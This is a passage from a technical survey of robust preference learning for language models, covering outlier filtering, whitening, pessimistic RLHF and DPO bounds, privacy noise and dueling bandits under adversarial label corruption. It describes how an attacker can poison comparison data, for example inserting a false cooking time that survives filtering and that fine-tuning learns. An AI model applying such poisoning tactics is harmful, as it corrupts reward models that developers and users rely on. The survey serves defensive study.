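Taking the median of each coordinate separately is no better. It limits the error in each coordinate to about ε, but 4,096 errors of 0.01 combine to ε√d = 0.64. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, can be just as far off. A median that checks every possible direction has an error of only about ε, but computing it is NP-hard in general. Filtering runs in polynomial time and has an error of about ε√log(1/ε) = 0.02, whatever the dimension. (All these figures ignore constants.)

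### The filtering algorithm

Filtering works because outliers that move the average far also raise the variance. If a share ε of the points moves the average by δ in some direction, those points lie on average δ/ε from the true mean in that direction, so they add about ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance. In the example this is 0.64²/0.01 = 41, in a direction where clean data have a variance of 1. Outliers scattered in random directions are harder to find, but their effects on the average mostly cancel.

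One version of the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Compute the average and the covariance matrix of the remaining points.
2. Find the direction of largest variance, which is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix.
3. If the variance along it is close to 1, stop and return the average.
4. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the average along this direction, and set all scores outside the top ε share to zero.
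5. Draw a random threshold between zero and the highest score, remove every point whose score reaches it, and return to step 1.

If the attacker's points all coincide, each scores about 4,000 and together they make up the top 1%, so the first round removes exactly those points. Against subtler attacks, the filter also removes some clean points. A point's chance of removal is proportional to its score, and whenever the variance is clearly too high, the outliers account for at least half of the total score. Each round therefore removes, on average, at least as many outliers as clean points. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that, with probability at least 2/3, the clean points removed and the outliers remaining together never make up more than a 6ε fraction of the dataset.

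When the filter stops with a largest variance of 1 + λ, the remaining outliers can shift the average by at most about √(ελ). With λ = 0.04 and ε = 1%, that is 0.02. But the version in *Robust Generalized Method of Moments* (2021) stops once the variance is below 24 times the assumed bound for clean data, so an attacker could shift the average by √(0.01 × 23) = 0.48 without the filter removing anything. That is not much better than 0.64. A developer with some trusted data can use it to set a lower threshold.

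Running time is a smaller concern. According to *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022), most filters may need on the order of d rounds. In the tests on real data that Diakonikolas and Kane describe, however, randomized filters typically stopped after a few.

### What filtering assumes about honest data

The proof requires the clean data to be *stable*, meaning that removing any ε share of them barely changes the average or the variance in any direction. Data with tails like those of a normal distribution are stable enough to give the error of 0.02. If the clean data have bounded variance but possibly heavy tails, the error grows to about √ε, or 0.1. Klivans, Kothari and Meka (2018) prove in *Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression* that linear regression requires some assumption of this kind.

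Preference data can easily violate stability, because prompts cluster by topic. Suppose 0.5% of honest comparisons concern medical emergencies, and their feature differences lie 20 units from the average along one direction. They add 0.005 × 20² = 2 to a variance of 1, so the filter will start removing them. Trimming singles out dissenting votes, whereas the filter ignores labels and singles out unusual subjects. *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2021) quotes Peter Huber's advice that, when regression data contain sizable minority groups, the statistician's task is "not to suppress them, but to disentangle them". A developer should read a sample of the flagged comparisons before deleting any.

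### Filtering before fitting the reward

Real features do not all have variance 1. If length has a variance of 100 and accuracy has a variance of 0.01, an attack that adds 0.5 to the variance of accuracy is too small to notice next to the variance of length. *Whitening* rescales the data so that every direction has variance 1 when there is no attack. After whitening, the same attack raises the variance of accuracy from 1 to 51.

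Whitening needs an estimate of the covariance, but the sample covariance is unsuitable because it includes the attacker's points. Rescaling by it would give every direction a variance of exactly 1, so no direction would stand out to the filter. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a robust alternative. The covariance of centred data is the average of the matrices vvᵀ, so their method treats each matrix as a long vector and estimates the average by filtering. It starts from twice the sample covariance, which is a safe upper bound because corruption can greatly inflate variance but cannot reduce it by much. Each round uses the current bound to rescale the data and obtain a tighter one. For normally distributed data, the final relative error is about ε log(1/ε), or 4.6% at ε = 1%.

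Mandal and colleagues combine these steps in their algorithm for data that cover every feature direction:

1. Split the comparisons at random into three equal parts.
2. Use the first part to compute a robust estimate Σ̂ of the average of vvᵀ.
3. Whiten the second part by multiplying each v by Σ̂^(−1/2).
4. Filter the whitened feature differences.
5. Fit the reward weights to the remaining comparisons by trimmed maximum likelihood.

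The third part is for training the policy. Filtering and trimming deal with different attacks, since a reversed label on an ordinary pair of answers passes the filter and an extreme feature vector can survive trimming. Awasthi and colleagues prove that, when the covariance is known, combining the two gives an error of order ε log(1/ε), the same as trimming gives under label corruption alone. The corrupted points that survive filtering have limited variance in every direction, so a small group of them cannot change the fit much.

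The guarantee of Mandal and colleagues is much weaker for realistic numbers of features. They bound the error in the reward weights by a constant times

(ε/ξ) · exp(2L + √log(1/(2pε))),

where L is the maximum length of a feature vector and p is the probability that the bound fails. With L = 1 and 4,096 features, their condition that ξ be at least 5ε limits ε to 0.02%, or one comparison in about 5,000. At that ε and p = 5%, the bound is at least 40 times the unspecified constant, while the true weight vector has length at most 64. Rescaling the features doesn't help. Allowing ε = 5% would take L = 256, and the bound would then contain a factor of e^512.

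The covariance step also requires a lot of computation. The method Mandal and colleagues cite for it runs in time nd raised to a power that grows with log(1/ε). With n = 1.6 million comparisons and d = 4,096 features, even (nd)² is 4.5 × 10¹⁹. Their simulations used a grid world, not a language model.

### Other estimators

One can filter gradients instead of features. A comparison affects logistic regression only through its gradient, which is its pull times v, so a comparison with an extreme v but almost no pull is harmless and can stay. Diakonikolas and Kane describe two ways to do this. The first replaces the average gradient with a robust average at every training step. The second trains normally until the gradient is close to zero, filters the individual gradients, and repeats until the filter removes nothing more. The second is much faster in practice. Both require the clean gradients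 to have bounded variance at every value of the weights. Their error is about √ε, which is 0.1 at ε = 1%, compared with 0.046 for filtering features and then trimming, but they need weaker assumptions about the tails of the features.

Pensia and colleagues studied linear regression, where a single corrupted point can have an unlimited effect on convex estimators. They filter the features first and then run a standard robust regression. After filtering, the same estimators have guarantees close to those for clean features.

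An older approach is to give comparisons with unusual features less weight and then fit as usual. *Robust estimation in generalized linear models based on the normal quantiles* (2026) compares several such estimators for logistic regression and finds that the ones it proposes are highly accurate on clean data and strongly resistant to outliers. Those tests used 100 observations and five features, so the results may not carry over to larger problems. *Robust and Sparse Generalized Linear Models for High-Dimensional Data* (2026) finds that, with 100 to 200 features, two versions of a trimmed estimator often had larger errors than the Lasso, a standard method with no protection against outliers.

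### How many comparisons this takes

Even without corruption, the average of n vectors with d features each has a sampling error of about √(d/n). This error falls to ε when n reaches d/ε², and after that corruption is the main source of error. With ε = 5%, that takes about 154,000 comparisons for 384 features and 1.6 million for 4,096.

The algorithm needs many more examples if it must also learn the covariance of the features. Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart (2018) studied this case for normally distributed features in *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression*. About d/ε² examples are enough in principle, but their efficient algorithm uses about d²/ε² more to estimate the covariance.

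| Features | ε | Covariance known: d/ε² | Extra to learn the covariance: d²/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 5% | 154,000 | 59 million |
| 384 | 1% | 3.8 million | 1.5 billion |
| 4,096 | 5% | 1.6 million | 6.7 billion |
| 4,096 | 1% | 41 million | 168 billion |

These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors. The main theorem of Mandal and colleagues also requires on the order of d/ε² comparisons, but a step in their appendix uses about d³/ε², or 23 billion for 384 features at ε = 5%.

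The table lists more data for lower corruption levels only because their target error is smaller. A developer with 160,000 comparisons, 384 features and 1% corruption can still use the guarantee for 5% corruption, which covers any smaller share.

The extra examples in the last column need no labels. If the developer's own language model wrote the answers, the developer can therefore generate as many further pairs as needed and compute the covariance from data that no attacker has touched. These pairs must come from the same prompts and model settings as the dataset. If outside contributors wrote the answers, the developer has no such source of clean data.

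The need for about d² examples may be hard to avoid. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that, with an unknown covariance and far fewer than d² examples, a *statistical query* algorithm either takes exponentially many queries or has an error of at least order √ε. Such algorithms use the data only through averages of chosen functions, as the robust algorithms they survey do. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm that uses fewer examples, but only for ε up to about 1/κ, where κ is the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest. If κ is 1,000, ε can be at most about 0.1%. The paper describes the best possible trade-off as unknown. All these results are for linear regression, so they are only a guide to what logistic regression needs.

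Accepting an error of √ε can be sensible. At ε = 5%, √ε is 0.22 and ε log(1/ε) is 0.15, so the billions of extra examples reduce the error only slightly. Pensia and colleagues reach the √ε rate when the unknown variances all lie between ½ and 2. They need about d log(d)/ε examples for the sampling error to fall to that level, which is 46,000 for 384 features and 680,000 for 4,096.

### Using fewer features

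Reducing the number of features, d, from 4,096 to 384 cuts d/ε² by a factor of 11 and d²/ε² by a factor of 114. It also raises the largest ε that satisfies Mandal and colleagues' coverage condition from 0.02% to 0.2%.

The usual way to reduce dimension is principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of largest variance. This is risky on corrupted data. In the earlier example, the attacker's direction has a variance of about 41 and every other direction about 1, so the attacker's direction would be the first component. A developer should choose the directions from trusted data or at random. Either choice can discard something the reward depends on, and collecting more comparisons will not recover it.

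*Sparsity* is the assumption that only k of the d features matter, though we don't know which. About k log(d/k)/ε² samples are then enough in principle to estimate a mean, or 88,000 when k = 50, d = 4,096 and ε = 5%. Known efficient algorithms need about k² log(d/k)/ε², or 4.4 million, which is more than the 1.6 million needed without sparsity. Ignoring constants, sparsity helps these algorithms only if k is below about 29 for this d. *High Dimensional Robust Sparse Regression* (2018) gives an efficient method for linear regression when both features and responses may be corrupted. The harder problem for language models is that sparsity may not hold, since nothing in ordinary training ensures that the reward depends on only a few entries of the feature vector.

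### When the network learns its features from the corrupted data

All these guarantees assume that φ is a fixed, known function. This is accurate if the features come from a frozen network trained before the attacker had any access. In that case, editing 1% of the comparisons corrupts 1% of the feature differences, and the attacker cannot choose v freely because some text has to produce it.

Fine-tuning the network on the same comparisons breaks this link. The network's parameters then depend on the edited answers, so the features of every comparison can change, including the 99% that the attacker didn't edit. No theorem that assumes a corrupted share below one half covers that case. Splitting the data, as Mandal and colleagues do, doesn't restore the guarantee, because a random split leaves edited answers in every part.

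The changes to honest comparisons may be small. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) simulates a related problem, in which labels follow the Bradley–Terry model on the true features but the reward model is fitted to slightly wrong ones. More comparisons improved the estimate, and larger feature errors tended to make it worse. But more data can't always remove all of the error. In linear regression with one feature, for example, independent measurement errors with a quarter of the feature's variance shrink the fitted weight to 80% of its true value, however many examples there are.

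Fine-tuning may also hide the outliers, because it adjusts the features to predict the labels. If an attacker inserts the same false claim into many preferred answers, the network may learn to represent that claim in the same direction as genuine quality. The edited comparisons would then look like ordinary good answers and add little variance for a filter to detect.

Filtering the gradients of the whole network does not require fixed features, and Diakonikolas and Kane include neural networks among the problems their framework covers. But d is then the number of trainable parameters. For a billion parameters and ε = 5%, d/ε² is 400 billion comparisons. Even with that many, the theory guarantees only a point where the true gradient is small, which for a neural network may not be a good solution.

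A workable compromise is to compute features with a frozen network trained before the dataset was collected, filter on those features, and fine-tune on the remaining comparisons. The guarantee then applies to a linear reward on the frozen features, not to the fine-tuned model. If an attacker changes "seven minutes" to "seventeen minutes" in an answer about boiling eggs, and the frozen network gives both versions nearly the same features, the filter will keep the edited answer. This hardly affects a linear reward on those features, because it gives both versions nearly the same score, but a fine-tuned network can learn to recommend seventeen minutes.

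## From a robust reward estimate to a policy guarantee

A reward estimate can be accurate on average and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose one good answer to a prompt has a true reward of 1, which the model estimates correctly, and 100 poor answers have a true reward of 0. Answers like the poor ones rarely appear in the data, so their estimated rewards have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. These errors average about zero, but the largest is typically around 2.5, so a policy that picks the answer with the highest estimated reward will almost always pick a poor one. Corruption makes this worse, because an attacker can aim the errors at answers that few comparisons cover.

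### Pessimism

A pessimistic method judges each policy by the lowest reward that the data leave plausible. In their unified analysis of RLHF and DPO, Zhou and colleagues first fit the reward weights by logistic regression, which gives an estimate θ̂. They then form a *confidence set* of all weights θ that satisfy

(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ(Σ̂ + λI)(θ̂ − θ) ≤ Γ².

Here Σ̂ is the average of vvᵀ over the feature differences in the data, λ is a small constant, and Γ is large enough for the set to contain the true weights with high probability. The set is wide in directions where the data vary little. The method chooses the policy whose worst-case advantage over a reference policy, across all weights in the set, is largest. If an answer's features differ from the reference answer's by u, its worst-case advantage is

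⟨θ̂, u⟩ − Γ√(uᵀ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹u).

For example, let the two features be accuracy and length. The compared answers typically differ by 0.5 in accuracy but only 0.05 in length. The estimated weights are 1 and 0.8, the true weights are 1 and −0.1, Γ is 0.05 and λ is negligible.

| Answer | Difference from reference (accuracy, length) | Estimated advantage | Worst-case advantage | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
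| A | (0.8, 0) | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| B | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

Trusting the estimate means choosing B, while pessimism means choosing A. The error of 0.9 in the weight on length changes the predicted log-odds of a typical comparison by only 0.045, so the estimate can fit the data well despite this error.

The reference policy is included because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. The earlier pessimistic analysis by Zhu and colleagues instead subtracts a fixed feature vector but doesn't specify which one to use. Zhou and colleagues point out that with a poor choice, such as zero, the uncertainty term can grow as √n while Γ shrinks as 1/√n, so the guarantee may never improve with more data.

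### From estimation error to the suboptimality gap

Write J(π) for a policy's true expected reward and Ĵ(π) for the score that training maximizes. The suboptimality gap between a target policy π† and the learned policy π̂ splits into three parts:

J(π†) − J(π̂) = [J(π†) − Ĵ(π†)] + [Ĵ(π†) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle part cannot be positive, because π̂ has the highest score. The gap is therefore at most any underestimate of the target policy plus any overestimate of the learned one. If training uses θ̂ without adjustment and no feature vector is longer than 1, each of these errors is at most the distance from θ̂ to the true weights θ*, so the gap is at most 2‖θ̂ − θ*‖. This bound is small only if θ̂ is accurate in every direction, which requires *uniform coverage*, a value of ξ well above zero.

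With pessimism, and with both policies measured against the reference, the overestimate disappears. The score is a worst case over a set that contains the true weights, so it cannot exceed the truth. Only the error at the target policy is left, and Zhou and colleagues prove that

gap ≤ 2Γ√(uᵀ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹u),

where u is now the average feature difference between the target and reference policies. If A is the target in the example, this limit is 0.16, and the poor coverage of long answers does not enter into it.

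The bound can be simplified using the *relative condition number* κ, which makes the gap at most about 3.5Γ√(dκ). For each direction in feature space, consider the mean squared difference between the target's answers and the reference's, divided by the mean squared difference between paired answers in the data. κ is the largest such ratio. If the target's answers typically differ from the reference's by 0.5 in length, while paired answers in the data typically differ by 0.05, κ is at least 100. A target that differs from the reference only in directions the data covers well has a small κ, even when ξ is zero.

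### Where ε/(γξ) and √ε/γ come from

These results turn any bound on the error of logistic regression into a bound on the policy. Under strong contamination of the labels, Zhou and colleagues obtain the following bias floors, up to constants:

- With uniform coverage, ε/(γξ).
- With coverage of the target only, √(dκ) · √ε/γ.

In both cases, the remaining error shrinks as 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors.

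Under uniform coverage, the average loss has a curvature of at least about γξ in every direction. If no feature difference is longer than 1, reversing one label changes the average gradient by at most 1/n, so reversing εn labels shifts it by at most ε. Training therefore settles within about ε/(γξ) of the true weights.

Without uniform coverage, an attacker can concentrate the corruption on a rare direction. Suppose one feature varies in only 1% of comparisons, by 1 each time, and the attacker reverses those labels, so ε = 0.01. The gradient shifts by up to 0.01 along that feature, whose root-mean-square size across the whole dataset is √0.01 = 0.1. The confidence set measures errors relative to that size, so the shift counts as 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, which is √ε. The other floor, ε/ξ, is no better on such data, because ξ is at most 0.01 and the floor is therefore at least 1.

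Zhou and colleagues reach these rates with ordinary maximum likelihood and present the rate of ε as an improvement on the ε log(1/ε) that Awasthi and colleagues proved for trimming. But the two results scale the features differently. If every feature has variance 1 before rescaling, typical feature vectors have length √d, and shrinking them to length 1 makes ξ about 1/d. On the original scale, the bound for maximum likelihood is therefore of order √d · ε/γ. With 4,096 features, the factor √d is 64, whereas the factor log(1/ε) in the trimming bound is 4.6 at ε = 1%.

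### Why DPO needs coverage of every policy

For DPO with log-linear policies, Zhou and colleagues prove a bias floor of B√κ_Π · √ε/γ, where B limits the length of the policy's parameter vector and γ is computed for log-odds up to βB. The constant κ_Π is the largest relative condition number of any policy in the class, including bad ones.

The coverage requirement comes from the KL divergence between the best policy and the learned one. This divergence depends on how features vary under some policy whose parameters lie between theirs. The learned policy could be anywhere in the class, so the intermediate one could be too, and the data must cover every policy in the class.

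If there are three possible answers, A, B and C, but the data compare only A and B, the DPO loss depends on the ratio of A's probability to B's and ignores C. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 6%, 3% and 91%. Pessimistic RLHF would give C a low worst-case reward, but DPO has no confidence set with which to do this. According to Zhou and colleagues, other researchers have proved that standard DPO cannot avoid depending on all-policy coverage.

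For a fixed range of rewards, B has to grow as 1/β, so the DPO bound grows as β shrinks. The factor β seems to cancel in the bound because a small β magnifies parameter errors but also limits the rewards that policies with parameter vectors of length at most B can represent.

### Problems with several steps

Mandal and colleagues study tasks with H steps, such as controlling a robot, in which each label compares two whole sequences of steps. They assume a *linear Markov decision process*, in which the reward at each step and the probabilities of the next state are linear in known features. The attacker may alter features as well as labels. They estimate the reward robustly, then pass the estimate to an existing algorithm for offline reinforcement learning on corrupted data. Their three results differ in what they assume about coverage.

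*Uniform coverage gives a floor of about ε.* Uniform coverage requires the data to vary in every direction, both in the difference between the two sequences' features and in their sum. One call to the reinforcement-learning algorithm is then enough, without pessimism. The rate is slightly worse than ε because the earlier bound on the reward weights has an extra factor that grows slowly as ε shrinks.

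*Coverage of the target alone gives ε^(1/4).* The confidence set now contains all reward weights whose likelihood is nearly as high as the estimate's. The method searches this set for the weights that minimize the best policy's advantage over the reference. This problem is convex, but the reinforcement-learning algorithm returns only a value for each set of weights, so the method estimates gradients by changing the weights slightly and comparing values. If each value has an error f, a change of size μ gives a gradient error of about f/μ. A larger μ reduces this error but smooths the function being minimized more heavily. The best choice of μ leaves an error of about √f. Since f is of order √ε, the final error is of order ε^(1/4).

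*A stronger condition on the target restores √ε.* Mandal and colleagues also assume a bounded *generalized coverage ratio* ν. In a direction where the target's average feature is m and the data's mean square is s, the relative condition number involves m²/s, while ν involves m²/s². With m = 0.5 and s = 0.0025, these ratios are 100 and 40,000. Under this assumption, a new reinforcement-learning algorithm can also return the average features of the policy it finds. Those averages are the gradient, so the method no longer has to estimate the gradient from differences.

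If the floor scales with ε, halving it requires halving ε. If it scales with √ε, ε must fall to a quarter of its value, and if it scales with ε^(1/4), to a sixteenth. The method with the ε^(1/4) floor also makes on the order of H^(3/2)d⁵/ε³ calls to the reinforcement-learning algorithm. With one step (H = 1), 384 features (d = 384) and ε = 5%, that is about 7 × 10¹⁶ calls, ignoring constants. The theorem requires the same number of comparisons, apparently because the proof treats the number of calls as a number of samples.

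With a single step and corruption only in the labels, Zhou and colleagues get a √ε bound that requires the data to cover just the target policy. They fairly describe this as a better result in an easier setting.

### The disputed step in the proof

Zhou and colleagues also report an error in the original proof of the uniform-coverage result. The proof requires a lower limit on the curvature of the log-likelihood. A comparison with predicted probability p contributes a curvature of p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4 and can be as low as γ. At p = 95%, for example, the curvature is 0.0475, about a fifth of the maximum. They say the original proof used the maximum, 1/4, as the lower limit. Correcting the inequality adds a factor of 1/γ to the bound.

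The revised version by Mandal and colleagues, dated July 2026, uses e^(−2L)/4 as the lower limit, where L is the maximum length of a feature vector. The final bound therefore contains e^(2L) instead of 1/γ. The inequality now has the correct direction, so the revision answers the objection, although it does not cite Zhou and colleagues.

But the new step assumes that no log-odds exceed L. That holds if the reward weights have length at most 1, but the same paper allows lengths up to √(Hd). With one step and 384 features, the log-odds could reach 19.6L, and the proof would need a factor of about e^(19.6L). The last line of the proof also gives a bound of order ε/ξ² when ξ is small, while the bound in the theorem is of order ε/ξ. Neither problem changes the dependence on ε, but the theorem's constants are smaller than the proof supports.

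### Square χPO and general function classes

All the results so far assume linear rewards or log-linear policies. *Square χPO*, by Zhou and colleagues, drops this assumption and still needs coverage of only the target. It combines the square loss on probabilities with χPO, an earlier variant of DPO that builds in pessimism. DPO computes the implied reward from log u, where u is the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. χPO uses u + log u instead.

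The extra term heavily penalizes large departures from the reference. At β = 0.1, a DPO policy makes an answer 100 times more likely than the reference does if the answer's fitted reward advantage is 0.46. Under χPO, the same change requires an advantage of 10.4, so a small overestimate of the reward can no longer move the policy far.

The guarantee has the form

gap ≲ e^(2R) · (V/R) · √C · (√(log|Π|/n) + √ε),

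where R is the maximum reward, V limits the implied reward differences and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. C is the *concentrability* of the target, the average under the target of its probability for an answer divided by the reference's. If the target always gives an answer that the reference gives 1% of the time, C is 100. Long texts make C grow quickly. A target that makes each of 100 successive words 10% likelier has a C of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800.

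The theorem assumes that the policy class contains the best policy for χPO's regularized objective, that β is well chosen and that training finds the exact minimum of the loss. Training a neural network does not guarantee finding that minimum. Square χPO's guarantee covers Huber contamination of labels, which is a weaker contamination model than the one in the unified analysis.

Zhou and colleagues expect that the floor under Huber contamination can be lowered from √ε to ε. A simple calculation supports this. A strong attacker can completely change the expected label on a share ε of the comparisons, so the mean squared change is about ε and the typical error is about √ε. Under Huber contamination, every expected label moves by at most about ε, so the mean squared change is at most about ε² and the typical error is at most about ε.

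The method also extends to preferences that violate the Bradley–Terry model, for example when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No single best answer exists in that case, so the goal is to find a policy that no other policy beats on average. The floor is still of order √ε, but coverage of a single target policy is no longer enough.

### Several agents

A 2026 extension covers games in which several agents act together and each label records every agent's preference. The aim is to find a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. The error is the most any agent could gain by such a change. Under strong contamination, with uniform coverage, the error is about ε.

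The weaker condition, *unilateral coverage*, includes the equilibrium and every deviation by a single agent, because checking an equilibrium requires knowing what each agent would receive by deviating. It gives an error of √ε. Both algorithms are computationally intractable. A quasi-polynomial algorithm, whose running time grows somewhat faster than any polynomial, achieves √ε for a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a weaker solution in which the agents follow a shared random plan that none of them would gain by rejecting in advance.

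### Privacy noise before or after the attack

When a collector flips labels at random for privacy, an attacker who changes labels after the flipping does more damage than one who changes them before it. Suppose 70% of honest labels favour A, the collector flips each label with probability 27% (a privacy parameter of 1), and an attacker changes 5% of all labels from A to B.

- If the attack comes first, A's share falls to 65%. The noise lowers it to 56.9%, and the correction for the noise restores 65%.
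- If the noise comes first, A's share falls to 59.2%, and the attack lowers it to 54.2%. The correction turns this into 59.2%, so the attack has cost A almost 11 points instead of five.

The correction multiplies the effect of anything that happens after the noise by c = 1/(1 − 2η), which is 2.16 here and 4.1 at a privacy parameter of 0.5. When the attack comes after the noise, the floors in the unified analysis therefore rise to cε/(γξ) and c√(dκ) · √ε/γ, and for Square χPO under Huber contamination, √ε becomes √(cε). The sampling error grows by the factor c in either order.

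Zhou and colleagues tested the two orders on GPT-2-large with their financial-risk data and 10% corruption. With a privacy parameter of 0.5, the model's win rate was 64.4% when corruption came first and 58.6% when it came second. With a parameter of 1, the rates were 69.6% and 65.4%, with standard deviations of about 5 points over five runs. The corrupted labels were chosen at random, so the experiment did not test a targeted attack. The two orders also reversed different shares of the labels. At a parameter of 0.5, about 44% were reversed when corruption came second, compared with 40% when it came first.

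Randomized response protects annotators only if the noise is added before anyone stores the label. Anyone who tampers with the stored dataset therefore corrupts labels after the noise is added, which is the more harmful order.

### The guarantees compared

The table gives each bias floor without constants or logarithmic factors.

| Result | Contamination | Main assumptions | Bias floor | Tractability |
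|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, RLHF | strong, labels only | linear reward, uniform coverage | ε/(γξ) | convex reward fit |
| Zhou and colleagues, pessimistic RLHF | strong, labels only | linear reward, target covered | √(dκ) · √ε/γ | convex reward fit, then a worst-case policy search |
| Zhou and colleagues, DPO | strong, labels only | log-linear policies, all of them covered | B√κ_Π · √ε/γ | convex fit |
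| Mandal and colleagues | strong, labels and features | linear multi-step problem, uniform coverage | about ε · e^(2L)/ξ, as stated | one reinforcement-learning call, but a quasi-polynomial covariance step |
| Mandal and colleagues | strong, labels and features | linear multi-step problem, target covered | ε^(1/4) | about d⁵/ε³ calls |
| Mandal and colleagues | strong, labels and features | as above, plus bounded ν | √ε | about 1/(εν) calls |
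| Zhou and colleagues, *Square χPO* | Huber, labels only | general policy class, target covered | e^(2R)(V/R)√C · √ε | simple loss, but the theorem assumes an exact minimum |
| Multi-agent extension | strong | linear game, uniform coverage | about ε | intractable |
| Multi-agent extension | strong | linear game, unilateral coverage | √ε | intractable for Nash, quasi-polynomial for coarse correlated equilibria |

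### Which lower bounds are proved

With uniform coverage, the linear dependence on ε is the best possible. Zhou and colleagues cite a lower bound of order dε, proved for offline reinforcement learning with numerical rewards, and argue that it carries over because learning from comparisons is at least as hard. Their upper bound matches it, apart from the factor 1/γ, when ξ takes its largest possible value of 1/d. The claim that 1/ξ is also the right factor for less even coverage is a conjecture.

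They give no lower bound that includes 1/γ, though they note that the factor appears in nearly all existing results. Where the logistic curve is flat, corruption makes rewards hard to estimate, but it may still be easy to tell which answer is better. In the earlier example where 95% of labels favour A, the reward difference could be anything above 2.83, and A is the better answer throughout that range.

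Without uniform coverage, the proved lower bound is of order ε and the best upper bound is of order √ε. At ε = 1%, these differ by a factor of ten.

For privacy noise without an attack, the factor c in the sampling error matches a proved lower bound. The extra factor c for an attack after the noise matches known results for two simpler problems, mean estimation and offline bandits, where a learner uses logged numerical rewards to choose actions. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that this extra factor is also unavoidable for preference learning with uniform coverage, and they sketch an argument. Without uniform coverage, they suspect that the factor in their bound could be reduced from c to √c.

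## Training in rounds on online feedback and self-generated labels

Many developers train in rounds instead of on one fixed dataset. The current model writes new answers, a person or a model labels them, and training continues on the newly labelled answers. A wrong label can then do lasting damage, because it affects which answers the next round compares and, if the model does its own labelling, how it labels them.

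### Fresh human labels and the corruption budget

Theorists treat learning from fresh human labels as a *dueling bandit* problem. In each of T rounds, the learner sees a prompt, picks two answers and receives one label. For the related problem with numerical rewards, *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) measures an attack by the total change the adversary makes to the rewards over the whole run. With preference labels, each reversal counts as 1, so the *online corruption budget* C limits the total number of reversals over the T rounds. It corresponds to a corruption fraction of ε = C/T.

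The usual measure of performance is *regret*, which counts the cost of mistakes made while learning. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, define it as

Regret = Σₜ [2r(xₜ, best answer) − r(xₜ, aₜ) − r(xₜ, bₜ)],

where aₜ and bₜ are the two answers compared in round t. If the best answer has a reward of 1 and the learner compares answers worth 0.9 and 0.6, that round adds 0.5.

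A few reversals can make a learner discard the best answer early and never try it again. Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil (2021), in *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption*, show that earlier algorithms can have regret proportional to the number of rounds, T, after a number of reversals that grows only as log T. Their algorithm chooses among N fixed options and never eliminates any. It keeps a provisional winner and draws a random challenger in each round, so the attacker cannot know which comparison to corrupt. It also divides the rounds into increasingly long periods and estimates the options' strengths only from the latest one, which limits how long old corruption can do harm.

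The corruption term in the algorithm's bound is of order N²C/Δ, where N is the number of options and Δ is the smallest margin above 50% by which the best option beats another. The algorithm does not need to know C. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) reduces the term to order C, an improvement by a factor of 1,000 for ten options and Δ = 0.1.

Random challengers help only if the attacker must act before the learner chooses a pair. Di and colleagues study a stronger attacker, who sees the chosen pair and its original label before deciding whether to flip that label.

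### Uncertainty weighting

Against this attacker, Di and colleagues give less weight to comparisons in directions that earlier data covered poorly. Each comparison enters the logistic regression with weight

w = min(1, c/u), where u = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

Here v is the feature difference, c is a threshold, and Σ is a small multiple of the identity matrix plus the sum of γwvvᵀ over earlier comparisons. The uncertainty u is large when few earlier comparisons had feature differences in the direction of v. With c = 0.05, a comparison with u = 0.5 gets a weight of 0.1, and one with u = 0.02 gets a weight of 1.

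Reversing a label changes the regression's gradient by wv, whose size relative to Σ is wu. The weight w keeps this size at or below c, so C reversals widen the confidence set by at most cC. Setting c = √(d/γ)/C makes this widening about as large as the ordinary sampling error. Like Trim-K's score, the weight does not depend on the label, but it also depends on what other comparisons have already covered.

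The learner then picks the pair with the highest estimated rewards plus a bonus for uncertainty. This optimism is the opposite of the pessimism that suits a fixed dataset, and it makes sense here because new labels can correct an overestimate. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of order

d√T/γ + dC/γ.

The second term arises because the algorithm learns slowly from down-weighted comparisons. The uncertainties of these comparisons add up to at most about d/(cγ), and multiplying by the width of the confidence set, √(d/γ), gives dC/γ.

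In a million rounds √T is 1,000, so 1,000 reversals, or 0.1% of the labels, add as much to the regret bound as learning itself. Dividing the corruption term by T gives an average loss of dε/γ per round, which is the online counterpart of a bias floor. With 384 features, and with feature vectors and reward weights of length at most 1, γ is 0.105 and no round can add more than 4 to the regret. Ignoring constants, the bound is therefore informative only if ε is below about 0.11%.

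Di and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, but only for a preference curve whose slope is γ everywhere. The logistic curve in the Bradley–Terry model is much steeper near zero, where comparisons between two good answers fall. A refined version of their algorithm uses this steepness to remove the factor 1/γ from the √T term. The factor remains in the corruption term because the attacker can wait for comparisons on the flat part of the curve. Since the lower bound assumes a constant slope, it doesn't show whether that remaining factor is unavoidable under the Bradley–Terry model.

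The method also needs a value for C. If the true number of reversals exceeds it, the method guarantees only regret proportional to T. Setting C to √T does not change the order of the regret on clean labels. Di and colleagues cite a proof that an algorithm with near-optimal regret on clean labels cannot also withstand many more than √T reversals by an attacker who sees the learner's choices. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this trade-off by assuming the weaker attacker.

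### Rare bad outcomes and several sources

Ni and Lai extend uncertainty weighting to risk-sensitive RLHF, which judges a policy by its average reward over the worst share α of outcomes. Each episode produces a sequence of actions, and an annotator compares it with a fixed reference sequence. If the effects of actions are known, the regret over T episodes is of order

(d/γ)√(T/α) + dC/(γα).

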